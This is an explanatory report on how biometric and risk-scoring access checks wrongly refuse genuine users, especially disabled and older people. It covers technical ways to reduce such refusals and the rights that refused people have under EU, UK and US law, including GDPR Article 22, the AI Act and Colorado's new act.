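The typing benchmark also includes few older people. Only 592 of the 15,000 desktop typists in the test set, and 164 of the 5,000 phone typists, were 45 or over. Parkinson's disease mostly begins later in life, so the benchmark has little data on the ages when the disease is most likely to change someone's typing. Stragapede and colleagues also lacked records of most participants' first language, device and familiarity with keyboards, any of which could affect how often a typing gate refuses them.

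## How can wrong refusals be reduced without admitting attackers?

An operator can reduce wrong refusals by collecting better evidence, such as clearer pictures or a more recent profile, which makes genuine users easier to tell from impostors. It can also loosen the threshold to accept weaker evidence, but this admits more impostors as well as more genuine users. Or, when it is in doubt, it can ask for more proof, limit what the user can do or offer a fallback route instead of refusing.

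### Better capture

Better image capture helps people whose faces the camera records poorly. Palmetshofer and colleagues found that the face was hidden or out of view in 21 everyday false lockouts. If a prompt such as "raise your phone" had prevented all 21, the share of recordings with a false lockout would have fallen from 22.3% to 5%. That is a best case, because the researchers did not test whether the hidden faces caused the lockouts.

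Enrolling people with the phone in the position they normally use could also reduce wrong refusals. Volunteers often held the phone in front of their faces to enrol and then lowered it to type, which may have reduced their scores. The change takes little extra time and could help someone whose phone is mounted low on a wheelchair. An impostor would gain little, because the extra pictures still show the right person.

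For users who can't follow prompts, the operator can set the software to wait longer before locking the device. In the trial, the device locked after 42 seconds without a visible face, and a different setting would have extended this to 70 seconds. The longer wait would help someone who often has to look away, but it would give a thief who covered the camera the same extra time.

### A looser threshold

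In this trial, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 cut false lockouts by almost two-thirds but gave impostors more time on the phone. The slowest tenth of impostor lockouts took at least 29 seconds, up from 16.

Loosening the threshold helps people who score just below the old one. A user whose face consistently scores 0.45 would no longer be locked out, but a user who scores 0.35 would still be locked out after about two minutes. The change also weakens security for every account, including those of people who were never wrongly refused.

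### A threshold for each user

The operator could instead lower the threshold only for the people who need it. This is safe only if impostors score below the lowered threshold on those people's profiles. Suppose the usual threshold is 70 and one user's genuine attempts score between 60 and 75. A personal threshold of 58 would admit this user every time. If impostors on that account never score above 50, it would also keep them out, but if they score up to 65, it would let some of them in. The highly variable typists that Sae-Bae and Memon studied are closer to the second case.

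Personal thresholds can work well on average. *Active Authentication of Keyboard Users* achieved its 1% mean error by combining them with several typing signals, and the error stayed about the same when the researchers repeated the calculation on separate groups of 100 users. *Keystroke Dynamics Authentication For Collaborative Systems* (2009), a small early study, also got better results with individual thresholds than with a shared one.

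The main drawback of personal thresholds is that the operator needs enough genuine samples from each user to learn how much that user varies, and the people who vary most need to supply the most samples. Read plainly, NIST's fixed-threshold rule for biometric login would also rule out personal thresholds. A service not bound by the standard could use them and require a second form of proof on the accounts with the lowest thresholds.

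### A heartbeat instead of a password

Some people would do better with an access check that measures something else. *A New Authentication Approach for People with Upper Extremity Impairment* describes a method for people who wear a headset for activities such as rehabilitation or gaming. Each heartbeat moves the body slightly. Motion sensors in the headset record this movement for four seconds, and a neural network trained for that wearer checks whether the pattern is theirs. The wearer doesn't have to type, hold a phone or pose for a camera.

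The researchers built models for six people with upper extremity impairment and used data from 22 able-bodied people in the evaluation. The average equal error rate was 4.02% immediately after training and 10.02% about two months later.

At the threshold where the two error rates are equal, the models would at first have rejected about one in 25 genuine attempts and accepted the same share of impostor attempts. Two months later, both rates were one in ten, which is far more impostors than most operators would tolerate.

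The rise suggests that the profiles had aged. New recordings from the same people resembled the old ones less, so genuine and impostor scores overlapped more. Moving the threshold can't reduce that overlap. To keep accepting only 4% of impostors, the operator would have to reject more than 10% of genuine attempts.

Six people and two dates are too few to show how quickly such profiles age, or why. The headset might have sat differently the second time. Five wearers might have stayed at about 4% while the sixth rose to 40%.

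The method helps only people who wear a suitable headset, and its error rates are far too high for it to be the only check. *Designing Accessible Computing Device Authentication for People with Upper Extremity Impairment* (Lewis, 2023) evaluated the headset method alongside one based on recognising pictures. In a similar picture-based system, A3C, users pick out the faces of people they know and match each one with an animal. Fourteen people with upper extremity impairment tried A3C and reported that it was more usable and more secure than the methods they were used to. A relative or carer may know the same faces, but in a study with 268 participants the system was robust against attacks by people close to the user.

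### Keeping the profile up to date

The evidence of ageing is stronger for typing. Parkinson, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics*, had 85 people type 40 passwords four times each in each of eight weekly sessions. Across the four matchers tested, equal error rates ranged from 14.6% to 27.2% within the same week and from 25.5% to 37.1% with a seven-week gap. On average, each extra week raised the chance of a wrong decision by 1.7 percentage points.

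The matcher that was most accurate at the start was still the most accurate seven weeks later. Parkinson and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the matcher for its accuracy and re-enrolling users on a schedule to deal with ageing. None of the four matchers would work as the only check, since even the best one rejected about 80% of genuine attempts when set to admit 1% of impostors.

How often people need to re-enrol depends on the biometric trait. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study that followed the fingerprints of more than 15,000 people for up to 12 years and found little decline after controlling for image quality.

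Software can also update profiles during normal use. In *A Framework for Behavioral Biometric Authentication using Deep Metric Learning* (2020), models trained on one session accepted only 16.3% of genuine attempts made days later and 1.1% of those made months later. Updating the models with a fifth of the new data raised these rates to 92.4% and 77.6%. The rates cover only genuine users, so they don't show whether the updated models accepted more impostors.

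Automatic updating may fail the people who need it most. Software that learns only from sessions it accepts can follow a slow change in someone's typing, but a stroke may change their typing so much that the software refuses every attempt and never gets a new sample to learn from. If an impostor gets in, the software may also add their behaviour to the owner's profile, which makes the impostor easier to accept next time and the owner harder to recognise.

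An operator can reduce both problems by updating the profile only after the user has proved their identity in another way. The stroke patient enters a code or speaks to staff, and the software then learns the new typing pattern. The profile's security now depends on that other proof.

Methods for updating biometric templates are hard to compare from published results. *Performance Evaluation of Biometric Template Update* (Giot, Rosenberger and Dorizzi, 2012) tested one method on typing data from eight sessions and found that different evaluation procedures could lead to contradictory conclusions.

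### Combining several signals

The effect of adding a signal depends on how the gate combines it with the others. Suppose a face check and a typing check each reject 5% of genuine users and accept 1% of impostors, and their errors are independent. If users must pass both, the gate rejects 9.75% of genuine users and admits 0.01% of impostors. If passing either one is enough, the gate rejects only 0.25% of genuine users but admits about 2% of impostors. The gate can also add the two scores, so that a very good face match makes up for slightly unusual typing.

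Combining signals helps people who have trouble with only one of them. It does much less for someone whose tremor changes how they type and touch the screen and also blurs their selfies. An operator therefore needs signals that fail for different reasons.

Possession of a device is a good candidate for a second check. NIST allows biometric login only together with a physical authenticator, such as a phone or security key that holds a secret. A stranger who resembles the user would then also need the user's device.

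Passkeys work in a similar way. The phone stores a secret key for each account, and the user unlocks it with a fingerprint, face, PIN or pattern. According to Blessing and colleagues, people had set up passkeys on more than 400 million Google accounts by May 2024. *Guidance for Making FIDO Deployments Accessible to Users with Disabilities* (2022), from the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the standard, recommends passkey technology for disabled people because they can choose the unlocking method that suits them. However, someone who loses their only device may lose their accounts too. Copying the keys to a cloud service solves this, but an attacker who gets into the cloud account may then be able to reach the keys.

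### Asking for more proof

Asking for a code or another form of proof can turn a refusal into a short delay. This works well for a traveller with a new laptop who still has their phone, but less well for people who are stopped often. The user in the earlier example, whom a gate refused 146 times a year, would have to enter a code each time.

The FIDO Alliance notes that login codes sent by text or email are technically accessible, but that moving them from one place to another with assistive technology often takes advanced skill. An operator can instead let users approve the login on a device they have already set up for their needs.

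Attackers can sometimes get the extra proof from the user. *Adaptive Authorization as a Second Line of Defense* describes a 2022 breach at Uber in which an attacker with a contractor's stolen password kept triggering approval requests until the contractor accepted one. Extra proof can also be impractical. A doctor in an ambulance may have no time for another check, and a doctor working late on a home laptop may have no fingerprint scanner or smartcard reader.

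### Limiting what a doubtful session may do

The adaptive authorization proposal, published in 2026, is meant for such cases. After the user logs in, the system estimates how much risk remains and restricts the session's permissions accordingly. The risk score is the likelihood of a successful attack multiplied by the damage an attacker could do:

remaining risk = likelihood × impact

The impact depends on which records the session can reach, how sensitive they are and what the user can do with them. Permission to read a record counts as 0.25, to add entries 0.5, to change them 0.75 and to delete them 1. Reducing a user's permission from deleting to reading therefore cuts a record's contribution to the impact by three-quarters.

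The model also sorts tasks into essential, useful and optional, and calculates a penalty for lost functions, from 0 (no loss) to 1 (every task disabled). For each level of risk, a solver looks for the set of permissions with the lowest penalty. An administrator then chooses among these sets and can approve one in advance for a recurring situation, such as emergency access from an ambulance.

The researchers modelled three healthcare scenarios and three in industrial control. In healthcare, the risk fell by 23% to 48% before the solver had to disable any task:

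| Scenario | Login method | Risk at first | Risk with all tasks still enabled | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor in a café | Smartcard and fingerprint | 0.206 | 0.156 | 0.09 |
| Doctor in an ambulance | Smartcard | 0.326 | 0.168 | 0.36 |
| Doctor at home at night | Token and iris scan | 0.269 | 0.208 | 0.09 |

Going further was expensive. In the café scenario, the strictest option cut the risk by 88% but disabled five of the seven tasks.

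The proposal balanced risk and function better than a fixed minimum-permissions policy in all six scenarios, and better than a policy with preset rules for location and device in five of them. In the ambulance scenario, the risk was 0.229 under the proposal and 0.288 under the minimum-permissions policy, and the proposal's penalty was no higher.

All of these results come from a model. The researchers did not try the system with live users, simulate attacks or ask clinicians to assess the restrictions. They set many of the inputs by expert judgement and treat the risk scores as a way to compare options rather than as real probabilities. Every session in the model began with permission to delete every record, so a hospital that already withheld that permission would have less to gain. The essential tasks always remained available, but only because a constraint in the model prevented the solver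 from disabling them.

The proposal limits what people can do after they have logged in, but a gate could give similarly limited access to people it would otherwise refuse. A bank might let a doubtful customer see their balance and pay existing bills, but not add a new payee until they give more proof. This helps users whose most urgent needs are low-risk. An impostor could still see the balance, and with medical records, the main harm may be that an impostor can read them at all.

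The limits apply to both genuine and hijacked sessions because the system can't distinguish between them. A person whose typing always looks unusual could be restricted permanently unless proving their identity lifts the limits. Partial access is also useless for some purposes. For example, a courier who can see past earnings but can't accept deliveries still can't work.

### Fallback routes

People the automated check can't recognise at all need another way in. For returning users, this is often another factor, such as a PIN or a security key. NIST requires services that use biometric login to always offer a non-biometric option. Such a factor is the cheapest fallback, but it works only if the person has already set it up and can use it.

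New users have no earlier login to rely on. NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements* recommend, but do not require, that services offer a trusted referee when a face match or fraud check fails. The referee can meet the applicant by video or in person, look at additional documents and judge the case on the applicant's circumstances. Another person may vouch for the applicant, but must first prove their own identity to at least the same standard.

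A video call saves the applicant a journey, but attackers can feed forged video into it. NIST therefore requires staff to use random prompts, such as asking the applicant to move or to pass an object in front of their face. Someone who can't raise an arm could fail the call for the same reason they failed the automated check, unless the referee can choose a different prompt. NIST also requires training in how to spot signs that someone is manipulating or coercing the applicant, including distress and confusion, but people who have just been refused several times may also be distressed or confused.

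An in-person visit rules out forged video and helps people without a good camera or internet connection. However, the applicant has to take time to travel, and the operator has to pay for offices and staff. A code that links the visit to the unfinished online application can spare the applicant from starting again. Attackers can also deceive staff or persuade them to collude.

A fallback that is slow or hard to find leaves most of the unfairness in place. Suppose a gate refuses 10% of people with facial differences and 1% of everyone else, and half of those refused find the fallback, which takes five days. Then 5% of people with facial differences never get in and another 5% wait five days, compared with 0.5% each for everyone else. If 95% of those refused got through in ten minutes instead, people with facial differences would still need the fallback ten times as often, but only 0.5% of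 them would never get in. An operator has to measure the time from first attempt to entry for each group, and count the people who give up, to know whether a fallback works.

### A fallback compared with a looser threshold

Suppose 100,000 genuine users and 1,000 attackers try to enter a service. A strict gate refuses 5% of the genuine users and admits 1% of the attackers. The operator could add a fallback that admits 90% of the wrongly refused users and 2% of the attackers whom the gate stopped. Or it could loosen the threshold so that the gate refuses only 2% of genuine users but admits 5% of attackers.

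| | Genuine users shut out | Attackers admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Strict gate alone | 5,000 | 10 |
| Strict gate with fallback | 500 | 30 |
| Looser gate alone | 2,000 | 50 |

In this example, the fallback is better than the looser threshold for both genuine users and security, but it costs more to run. If each of the 5,000 refused users needs 15 minutes with a member of staff, the operator has to pay for 1,250 hours of work, plus the time staff spend on attackers.

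The advantage depends on how good the fallback is. If only half of the wrongly refused users found it and got through, 2,500 would remain shut out, more than with the looser threshold. If it admitted 10% of the stopped attackers instead of 2%, 109 attackers would get in in total, more than twice as many as with the looser threshold.

Blessing and colleagues note that recovery methods are often less secure than the main login, and that attackers exploit them for this reason. An attacker who knows that the fallback is weaker can choose it from the start, so a strict face check provides little protection if a caller can persuade helpline staff to grant access. The operator needs to measure wrong refusals and wrong acceptances across all routes together, because a low false match rate (FMR) at the face check reflects the security of that route alone.

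## What can a refused person demand under European and British law?

European and British law sometimes require the operator to have a human reconsider an automated refusal and to explain it, but they give a wrongly refused person no general right to be let in. The main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from assessing people's behaviour by automated processing alone.

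Article 22 covers only refusals that are serious enough. Suppose a bank's risk score locks Anna's account for nine days while she is abroad, and she can't pay her rent. Ben's refusal is less serious. He fails the face check in the same bank's app but gets in with a PIN a minute later.

### Did software alone decide?

No employee took part in either refusal, so both were solely automated. If a fraud analyst had studied Anna's logins and decided to lock the account, Article 22 would not apply. But Rijo quotes guidelines in which the EU's data protection authorities require human involvement that is "not a token review". An analyst who confirms 500 locks a day, about one a minute, and never overturns any is unlikely to meet that standard.

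A bank can therefore avoid Article 22 by having a competent person make each decision to lock. Someone would then have judged Anna's case before the lock, but she would have no right under Article 22 to demand another human judgement afterwards.

### How serious is the effect?

A legal effect changes someone's rights or contractual status. Rijo's examples are cancelling a contract and refusing a social benefit. The lock arguably has a legal effect on Anna, because it stops her making payments her contract entitles her to make. Even if it doesn't, nine days without access to her money is probably a similarly significant effect. Under the authorities' guidelines, significance depends on how far a decision changes a person's circumstances or choices, how long the effect lasts and whether it excludes them from something. Ben lost a minute, so Article 22 almost certainly doesn't cover his refusal.

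Repeated small refusals are harder to classify. If a gate refuses someone 146 times a year, for a minute each time, that person loses less than two and a half hours in total. Article 22 refers to "a decision", and it is unclear whether many trivial refusals can add up to a significant one. But if one refusal makes the person miss a shift at work, it may be significant enough on its own.

The Dutch data protection authority has treated temporary account locks as significant. In August 2026, it fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about drivers. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software temporarily deactivated accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and made the deactivation permanent if ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their Uber income while locked out.

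The fine is not final, because Uber has appealed. Uber says the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations, according to a report carried by Euronext. The suspected fraud included needless detours to raise fares, so the case concerns drivers' conduct more than their identity. The case still supports Anna's argument that even a temporary lock can be significant. It would give weaker support to someone locked out of a film-streaming account, who loses no income.

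The case was also slow. The French regulator received the drivers' complaint in 2020, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), so the fine came about six years later.

### When the law allows an automated refusal

Article 22 permits solely automated decisions with significant effects in three situations:

- **Contract:** the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
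- **Law:** EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the person's interests.
- **Consent:** the person has explicitly consented.

The bank would probably rely on its contract with Anna. An immediate automated lock may well be necessary, because a thief could empty the account before an analyst read the alert. The bank would have more trouble arguing that the lock had to last nine days without anyone reviewing it. Consent is a weak basis if Anna's only alternative was to go without a bank account, because under the GDPR consent is valid only when people are free to refuse.

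Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory introduction, lists fraud prevention and the security and reliability of a service among the purposes for which a law may authorise automated decisions. On the natural reading, an operator that calls its access check a security measure still needs such a law, or has to rely on contract or consent.

The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, lets banks use automated decisions when they check customers, but requires meaningful human intervention in any decision to turn a customer away. The customer can also ask for an explanation and challenge the decision.

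Face checks have to meet a stricter rule because the GDPR treats biometric data used to identify someone as sensitive, like data about health or ethnicity. A solely automated decision with significant effects may use sensitive data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, so a contract isn't enough. If Ben had no PIN and a failed face match locked him out of his account, the bank would need one of those two grounds. Offering a PIN also helps the bank rely on consent, because customers who have another way in can freely consent to the face check.

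The GDPR's definition of biometric data includes behaviour, so the same rule may cover a typing profile. It usually won't cover a risk score based on location and browser.

### What Anna and Ben can ask for

If the bank relies on contract or consent, Anna can give her side of the story, contest the lock and ask for a person at the bank to intervene. She might send her boarding pass to show that she was abroad. If the bank relies on a law that authorises the lock, that law must provide its own safeguards.

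The GDPR gives the bank a month to act on such a request, and up to two more months if the request is complex. Anna's nine-day lock could end before the bank had to reply.

Ben can't demand a human review under Article 22, but he can ask for a copy of the data the bank holds about him and have mistakes corrected. Someone wrongly listed as dead in a database has the same rights, even if the error has caused only short delays so far.

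Under EU payment law, a bank that blocks a card or another means of payment for security reasons must tell the customer why, unless doing so would compromise security or break the law. It must also lift the block once those reasons no longer exist.

### When a score is itself the decision

Banks often buy scores from other companies, so a refused customer may find that nobody accepts responsibility. The bank can't explain how the other company calculated the score, and that company can say it didn't refuse anyone.

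The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) on 7 December 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

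Suppose a fraud-detection company gives Anna's login a score of 87 out of 100, and the bank automatically locks every account that scores above 80. The bank draws strongly on the score, so the company has probably made a decision under Article 22 and needs a ground for it. The bank relies less on the score if it also considers ten other signals, or uses the score only to decide when to ask for a code. The Court did not set a percentage for how much the bank's decision must depend on the score.

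The comparison is limited because SCHUFA was about credit, and the Court has not yet applied it to a login score. Many security vendors also process data only on the bank's instructions, in which case the bank remains responsible for the decision.

The Court also described Article 22 as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if the person never objects to the automated decision. A regulator can therefore act even when people give up after a refusal and never complain.

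### What the operator has to explain

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions covered by Article 22. The Court explained this phrase on 27 February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles that the software had actually applied to her data.

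The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the formula alone would not be enough.

The Telenor model of login risk shows why this is more useful. Few customers could use the factors it multiplies together. But the bank could tell Anna that it locked her account mainly because she used an unfamiliar network, and that it would have let her in from her usual one.

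A face match is harder to explain in this way, because the numbers a neural network derives from a face have no everyday meaning. The operator could still say whether the picture was too dark, the document check failed or the two faces didn't match closely enough.

A company can't avoid explaining a decision just by claiming the details are a trade secret. It has to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information. The ruling dealt with trade secrets and other people's personal data, so it did not settle what information an operator may withhold on the grounds that disclosure would help attackers.

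### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The new text would have listed the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also have let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. Under that text, Anna could not have defeated the bank's argument simply by showing that an analyst could have reviewed her logins.

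The Council, which represents the member states, dropped these changes in a compromise text from February 2026. *Assessment of the first draft*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the deletion and recommended rejecting any attempt to reopen the article.

The changes soon returned in a different form. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text dated 21 May, kept the wording of a right and the three safeguards but appears to have restored the broader contract exception. Cyprus, then chairing the Council, presented the text to member states on 27 May, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*.

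The May text would also make it easier to use face and fingerprint checks when users control their own biometric data, for example by storing it on their phones. But its version of Article 22 still requires explicit consent or a substantial public interest for automated decisions that use such data and have significant effects, so an operator could not rely on the new permission alone to refuse someone access.

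The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The May text was a draft, so its wording on Article 22 may have changed before the vote.

Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament agrees its own position (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Rudl reports that it should do so in February. Parliament has more than 1,000 amendments to deal with (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Meanwhile, the existing Article 22 remains in force.

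### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, gives people a separate right to an explanation. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers decisions that a human makes with the help of software. People can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on them and they believe that this effect harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

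This right covers only certain systems that the Act lists as high-risk in Annex III, and most security gates are not among them.

| System | High-risk under Annex III? |
|---|---|
| Selfie check that only confirms a claimed identity | No, Annex III excludes it |
| Software that detects financial fraud | No, Annex III excludes it from the credit-scoring category |
| Credit scoring of loan applicants | Yes |
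| Software that assesses eligibility for essential public benefits | Yes |
| Software that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour | Yes |

A person could therefore get an explanation if a bank refused them a loan because of a credit score, but not if a face check wrongly stopped them from applying. The Act excludes identity checks because, according to a recital, they probably affect people's rights less than systems that identify many people without their involvement. That is reasonable for a ten-minute delay at an airport, but less convincing for the person in Face Equality International's survey whose job offer depended on an identity check that their face could not pass.

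Some automated access systems may still count as high-risk under the Act. The exclusion applies only to systems whose sole purpose is to confirm an identity, so adding emotion recognition to a face check could make it high-risk. Risk-scoring software that monitors couriers' behaviour and suspends them might fall into the employment category.

The EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for those listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those covered by Annex I, which concerns regulated products, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Article 86 is in a different chapter from these duties, but it applies only to systems classed as high-risk, so people may struggle to use it before December 2027.

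### Suspended accounts on online platforms

The Digital Services Act, which regulates online services in the EU, has more detailed appeal rules. They apply when a platform such as a social network or marketplace suspends an account because the user's content is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. The platform must give reasons and say whether it used automated means. The user has at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform can't use software alone to decide the complaint. If the complaint fails, the user can take it to a certified independent body, which normally has 90 days to decide but can't force the platform to comply.

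These rules cover some automated access decisions, depending on the reason for the refusal. If a marketplace suspends a seller because software wrongly flags their profile as impersonating someone else, the seller can probably appeal. If it blocks a login because the attempt looks like a thief's, the rules probably don't apply, because the marketplace isn't objecting to anything the user posted. The rules also don't cover ordinary bank accounts or benefits portals, and the smallest platforms are exempt from the complaint rules.

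EU law gives couriers and drivers stronger rights. The Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons, and has two weeks to answer a request for review. The directive doesn't apply in Britain, where Manjang worked, but its rules would have barred Uber from leaving the decision to suspend someone like him to software.

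### Britain's looser rule

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but on 5 February 2026 the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22 with the less restrictive Articles 22A to 22D. Operators may now generally make solely automated decisions with significant effects if they provide safeguards. If Anna's bank were British, it would no longer have to show that the lock was necessary for her contract, authorised by law or covered by her consent. It would still need an ordinary legal basis for using her data.

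The 2025 Act created a list of "recognised legitimate interests", including crime prevention, that organisations can use as a legal basis for processing personal data without weighing their interests against the individual's. But an organisation that relies on this list can't make a significant decision by software alone. To lock Anna's account automatically, the bank would need another basis, such as the ordinary legitimate-interests test, which requires that weighing.

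Stricter conditions still apply to sensitive data. A British bank that wants to refuse someone automatically after a failed face match needs either the person's explicit consent, or a substantial public interest combined with a contractual need or legal authority. British law recognises preventing fraud and detecting unlawful acts as substantial public interests, so a bank may find the second option easier than getting consent.

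British law sets out the safeguards more explicitly than EU law. The operator must give people information about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the outcome. *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, explains what these duties involve. The ICO labelled the guidance a draft in its 31 March 2026 update, so the details may change.

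Under the draft, the operator has to explain the particular decision, including which factors contributed to it and whether another company's data influenced it. A general privacy notice is not enough. When the operator announces the decision, it should also tell the person how to challenge it. Anna would learn about the unfamiliar network on the day of the lock, without first having to request her data.

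The draft also distinguishes human involvement, which happens before a decision, from human intervention, which the person requests afterwards. Random spot checks by staff therefore don't meet the duty to provide intervention. Reviewers should be suitably trained, have access to all the relevant data and have the authority to change the decision. They should also consider any new evidence the person provides. Uber sent Manjang's complaint to a team that could not see his face-check records, so that review would not have met these requirements.

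As under the EU rules, operators must act on a challenge within one month, or three if it is complex. The ICO also advises them to monitor the results. If reviewers regularly overturn decisions, the automated system may need fixing.

### What contesting adds to a second look

A bank could have a human review Anna's case without giving her much chance to change the result. The reviewer might open her file, see that 87 is above the threshold of 80 and confirm the lock.

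*The Right to Contest AI*, by the American legal scholars Kaminski and Urban (2021), examines what else people need to contest a decision. They model the right on due process, the principle that important decisions about people should follow a fair procedure. They distinguish precise rules from general standards, and rights to a procedure from rights that also determine when the person should win. The GDPR's right to contest is a general standard about procedure, so it doesn't specify what evidence is enough, who has to prove what, or when the bank must unlock the account.

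American law on disputed credit card charges is much more precise. A cardholder normally has 60 days to report a billing error. The card company must acknowledge the complaint within 30 days and resolve it within 90, and can't collect the disputed amount while it investigates.

An equally precise rule for locked accounts might require the bank to tell Anna which login caused the lock and unlock the account within two days if she proves her identity by an agreed method. If the bank still refused, it would have to give reasons, and she could appeal to an independent body. Under the GDPR, she can complain to a regulator or go to court, but the Uber drivers' experience shows how long a complaint can take.

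Precise rules can also help attackers, because an impostor can contest a refusal too. If the bank had to unlock an account for anyone who sent a copy of the owner's passport, a thief with a stolen scan could get in.

Even a well-designed right to contest decisions helps only the people who use it. Kaminski and Urban propose this right as an addition to general regulation of AI systems. To help people who never contest a wrong refusal, a regulator or the operator would have to investigate the system that refused them.

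## What do American rules require, and do they cover security checks?

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 22 of the GDPR, so a refused person's rights depend on where they live, what they were refused and who ran the check. From 1 January 2027, companies must follow rules on automated decisions adopted by Colorado and California. Colorado's rules exclude most security checks. California's have no such exclusion, but they cover fewer kinds of decision. NIST's digital identity guidelines deal directly with identity checks, but they bind only federal agencies.

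Suppose Carla, who has facial paralysis, applies online for unemployment benefit. The state agency pays a private company to check applicants' identities. The company's software compares her selfie with her driving licence, finds no match and stops her from submitting the application, without any employee looking at the pictures.

### Human review in Colorado

Colorado's governor signed *Senate Bill 26-189* in May 2026. The act covers "consequential decisions" about education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, healthcare, and essential government services and public benefits. Unlike Article 22, it also applies when a person makes the decision with the help of software, if the software's output affects the result and is more than a trivial factor.

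A company must tell people before it uses such software, though a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. It must also explain how to find out the software's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. Like the GDPR's one-month deadline, the 30-day deadline is too long to help someone like Anna, whose account lock lasted nine days.

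The person can then ask for "meaningful human review", which has five parts:

- The company designates a reviewer with the authority to approve, change or override the decision.
- The reviewer considers the relevant primary evidence that is available.
- The reviewer has training in how to conduct the review.
- The reviewer does not default to the software's output.
- The reviewer has enough information to understand what the output is for, its main limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the principal factors that produced it. The company doesn't have to disclose source code, model weights or other trade secrets.

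In a face check, the primary evidence is the two pictures, so a reviewer who sees only the match score has not done what the act requires. But the reviewer does not have to consider evidence that is unavailable. If the company has already deleted the selfie to protect the applicant's privacy, the score may be the only evidence left.

The person can also have inaccurate personal data corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores. This would help someone wrongly listed as dead, but not Carla, because both her photographs are accurate and her problem is the score.

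### The "commercially reasonable" limit

A company has to offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The act doesn't define this phrase or specify whether the refused person's losses count.

Suppose each review takes 15 minutes of staff time at $40 an hour, and so costs $10. A company that receives 100 requests a year would pay $1,000, which it could hardly call unreasonable. With 100,000 requests, a company would pay $1 million and have a better argument for refusing, even though its software may have harmed far more people. A regulator could avoid this by comparing the cost of one review with what one person stands to lose.

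The attorney general must adopt rules on these rights by 1 January 2027, and those rules could clarify the limit. They could also set a deadline for the review, which the act does not do.

### Colorado's exclusions for security and fraud checks

The Colorado General Assembly left several activities out of its definition of a consequential decision. One exclusion covers technologies used for cybersecurity, which would normally include a risk score that protects logins. Another covers technologies used for fraud prevention, such as identity verification.

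The act also excludes technologies used to comply with financial sanctions and with the Red Flags Rule, which requires banks and other creditors to look for signs of identity theft. Facial recognition qualifies for that exclusion only if its sole purpose is to confirm someone's identity, as in a selfie check. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction.

The fraud exclusion contains a phrase that might narrow it. The act lists identity verification, consumer identification, monitoring and reporting controls, followed by the words "required under state or federal law". There are at least three ways to read this:

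- The phrase applies only to reporting controls. The act then excludes every identity check meant to prevent fraud.
- The phrase applies to all four examples. An identity check that no law requires is then not one of the examples, but it is still a form of fraud prevention, which the act excludes anyway.
- The phrase applies to fraud prevention as a whole. The act then excludes only checks that a law requires.

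The best argument for limiting the exclusion to legally required checks is that the phrase would otherwise make almost no difference, and courts usually assume that lawmakers included every phrase for a reason. But "including" normally introduces examples without limiting the general term before it. A company could also try to rely on the cybersecurity exclusion instead, which has no similar phrase. The broader exclusion therefore seems more likely, but no court has interpreted the act, which is not yet in force.

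Even the narrower exclusion would leave out many checks at banks, because federal law requires banks to identify new customers. The difference between the narrower and broader exclusions matters more for a landlord who chooses to ask prospective tenants for a selfie. The number of checks excluded could also depend on whether the law must require a face comparison specifically or just an identity check. Laws often require an agency to establish who an applicant is without requiring it to compare faces, so few selfie checks would be excluded if "required" refers to the specific technology.

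### Carla's chances in Colorado

If the act excludes all identity checks meant to prevent fraud, Carla can't demand a review of the failed selfie check. If it excludes only legally required checks, her right to a review depends on whether the law that governs her benefit requires the selfie check.

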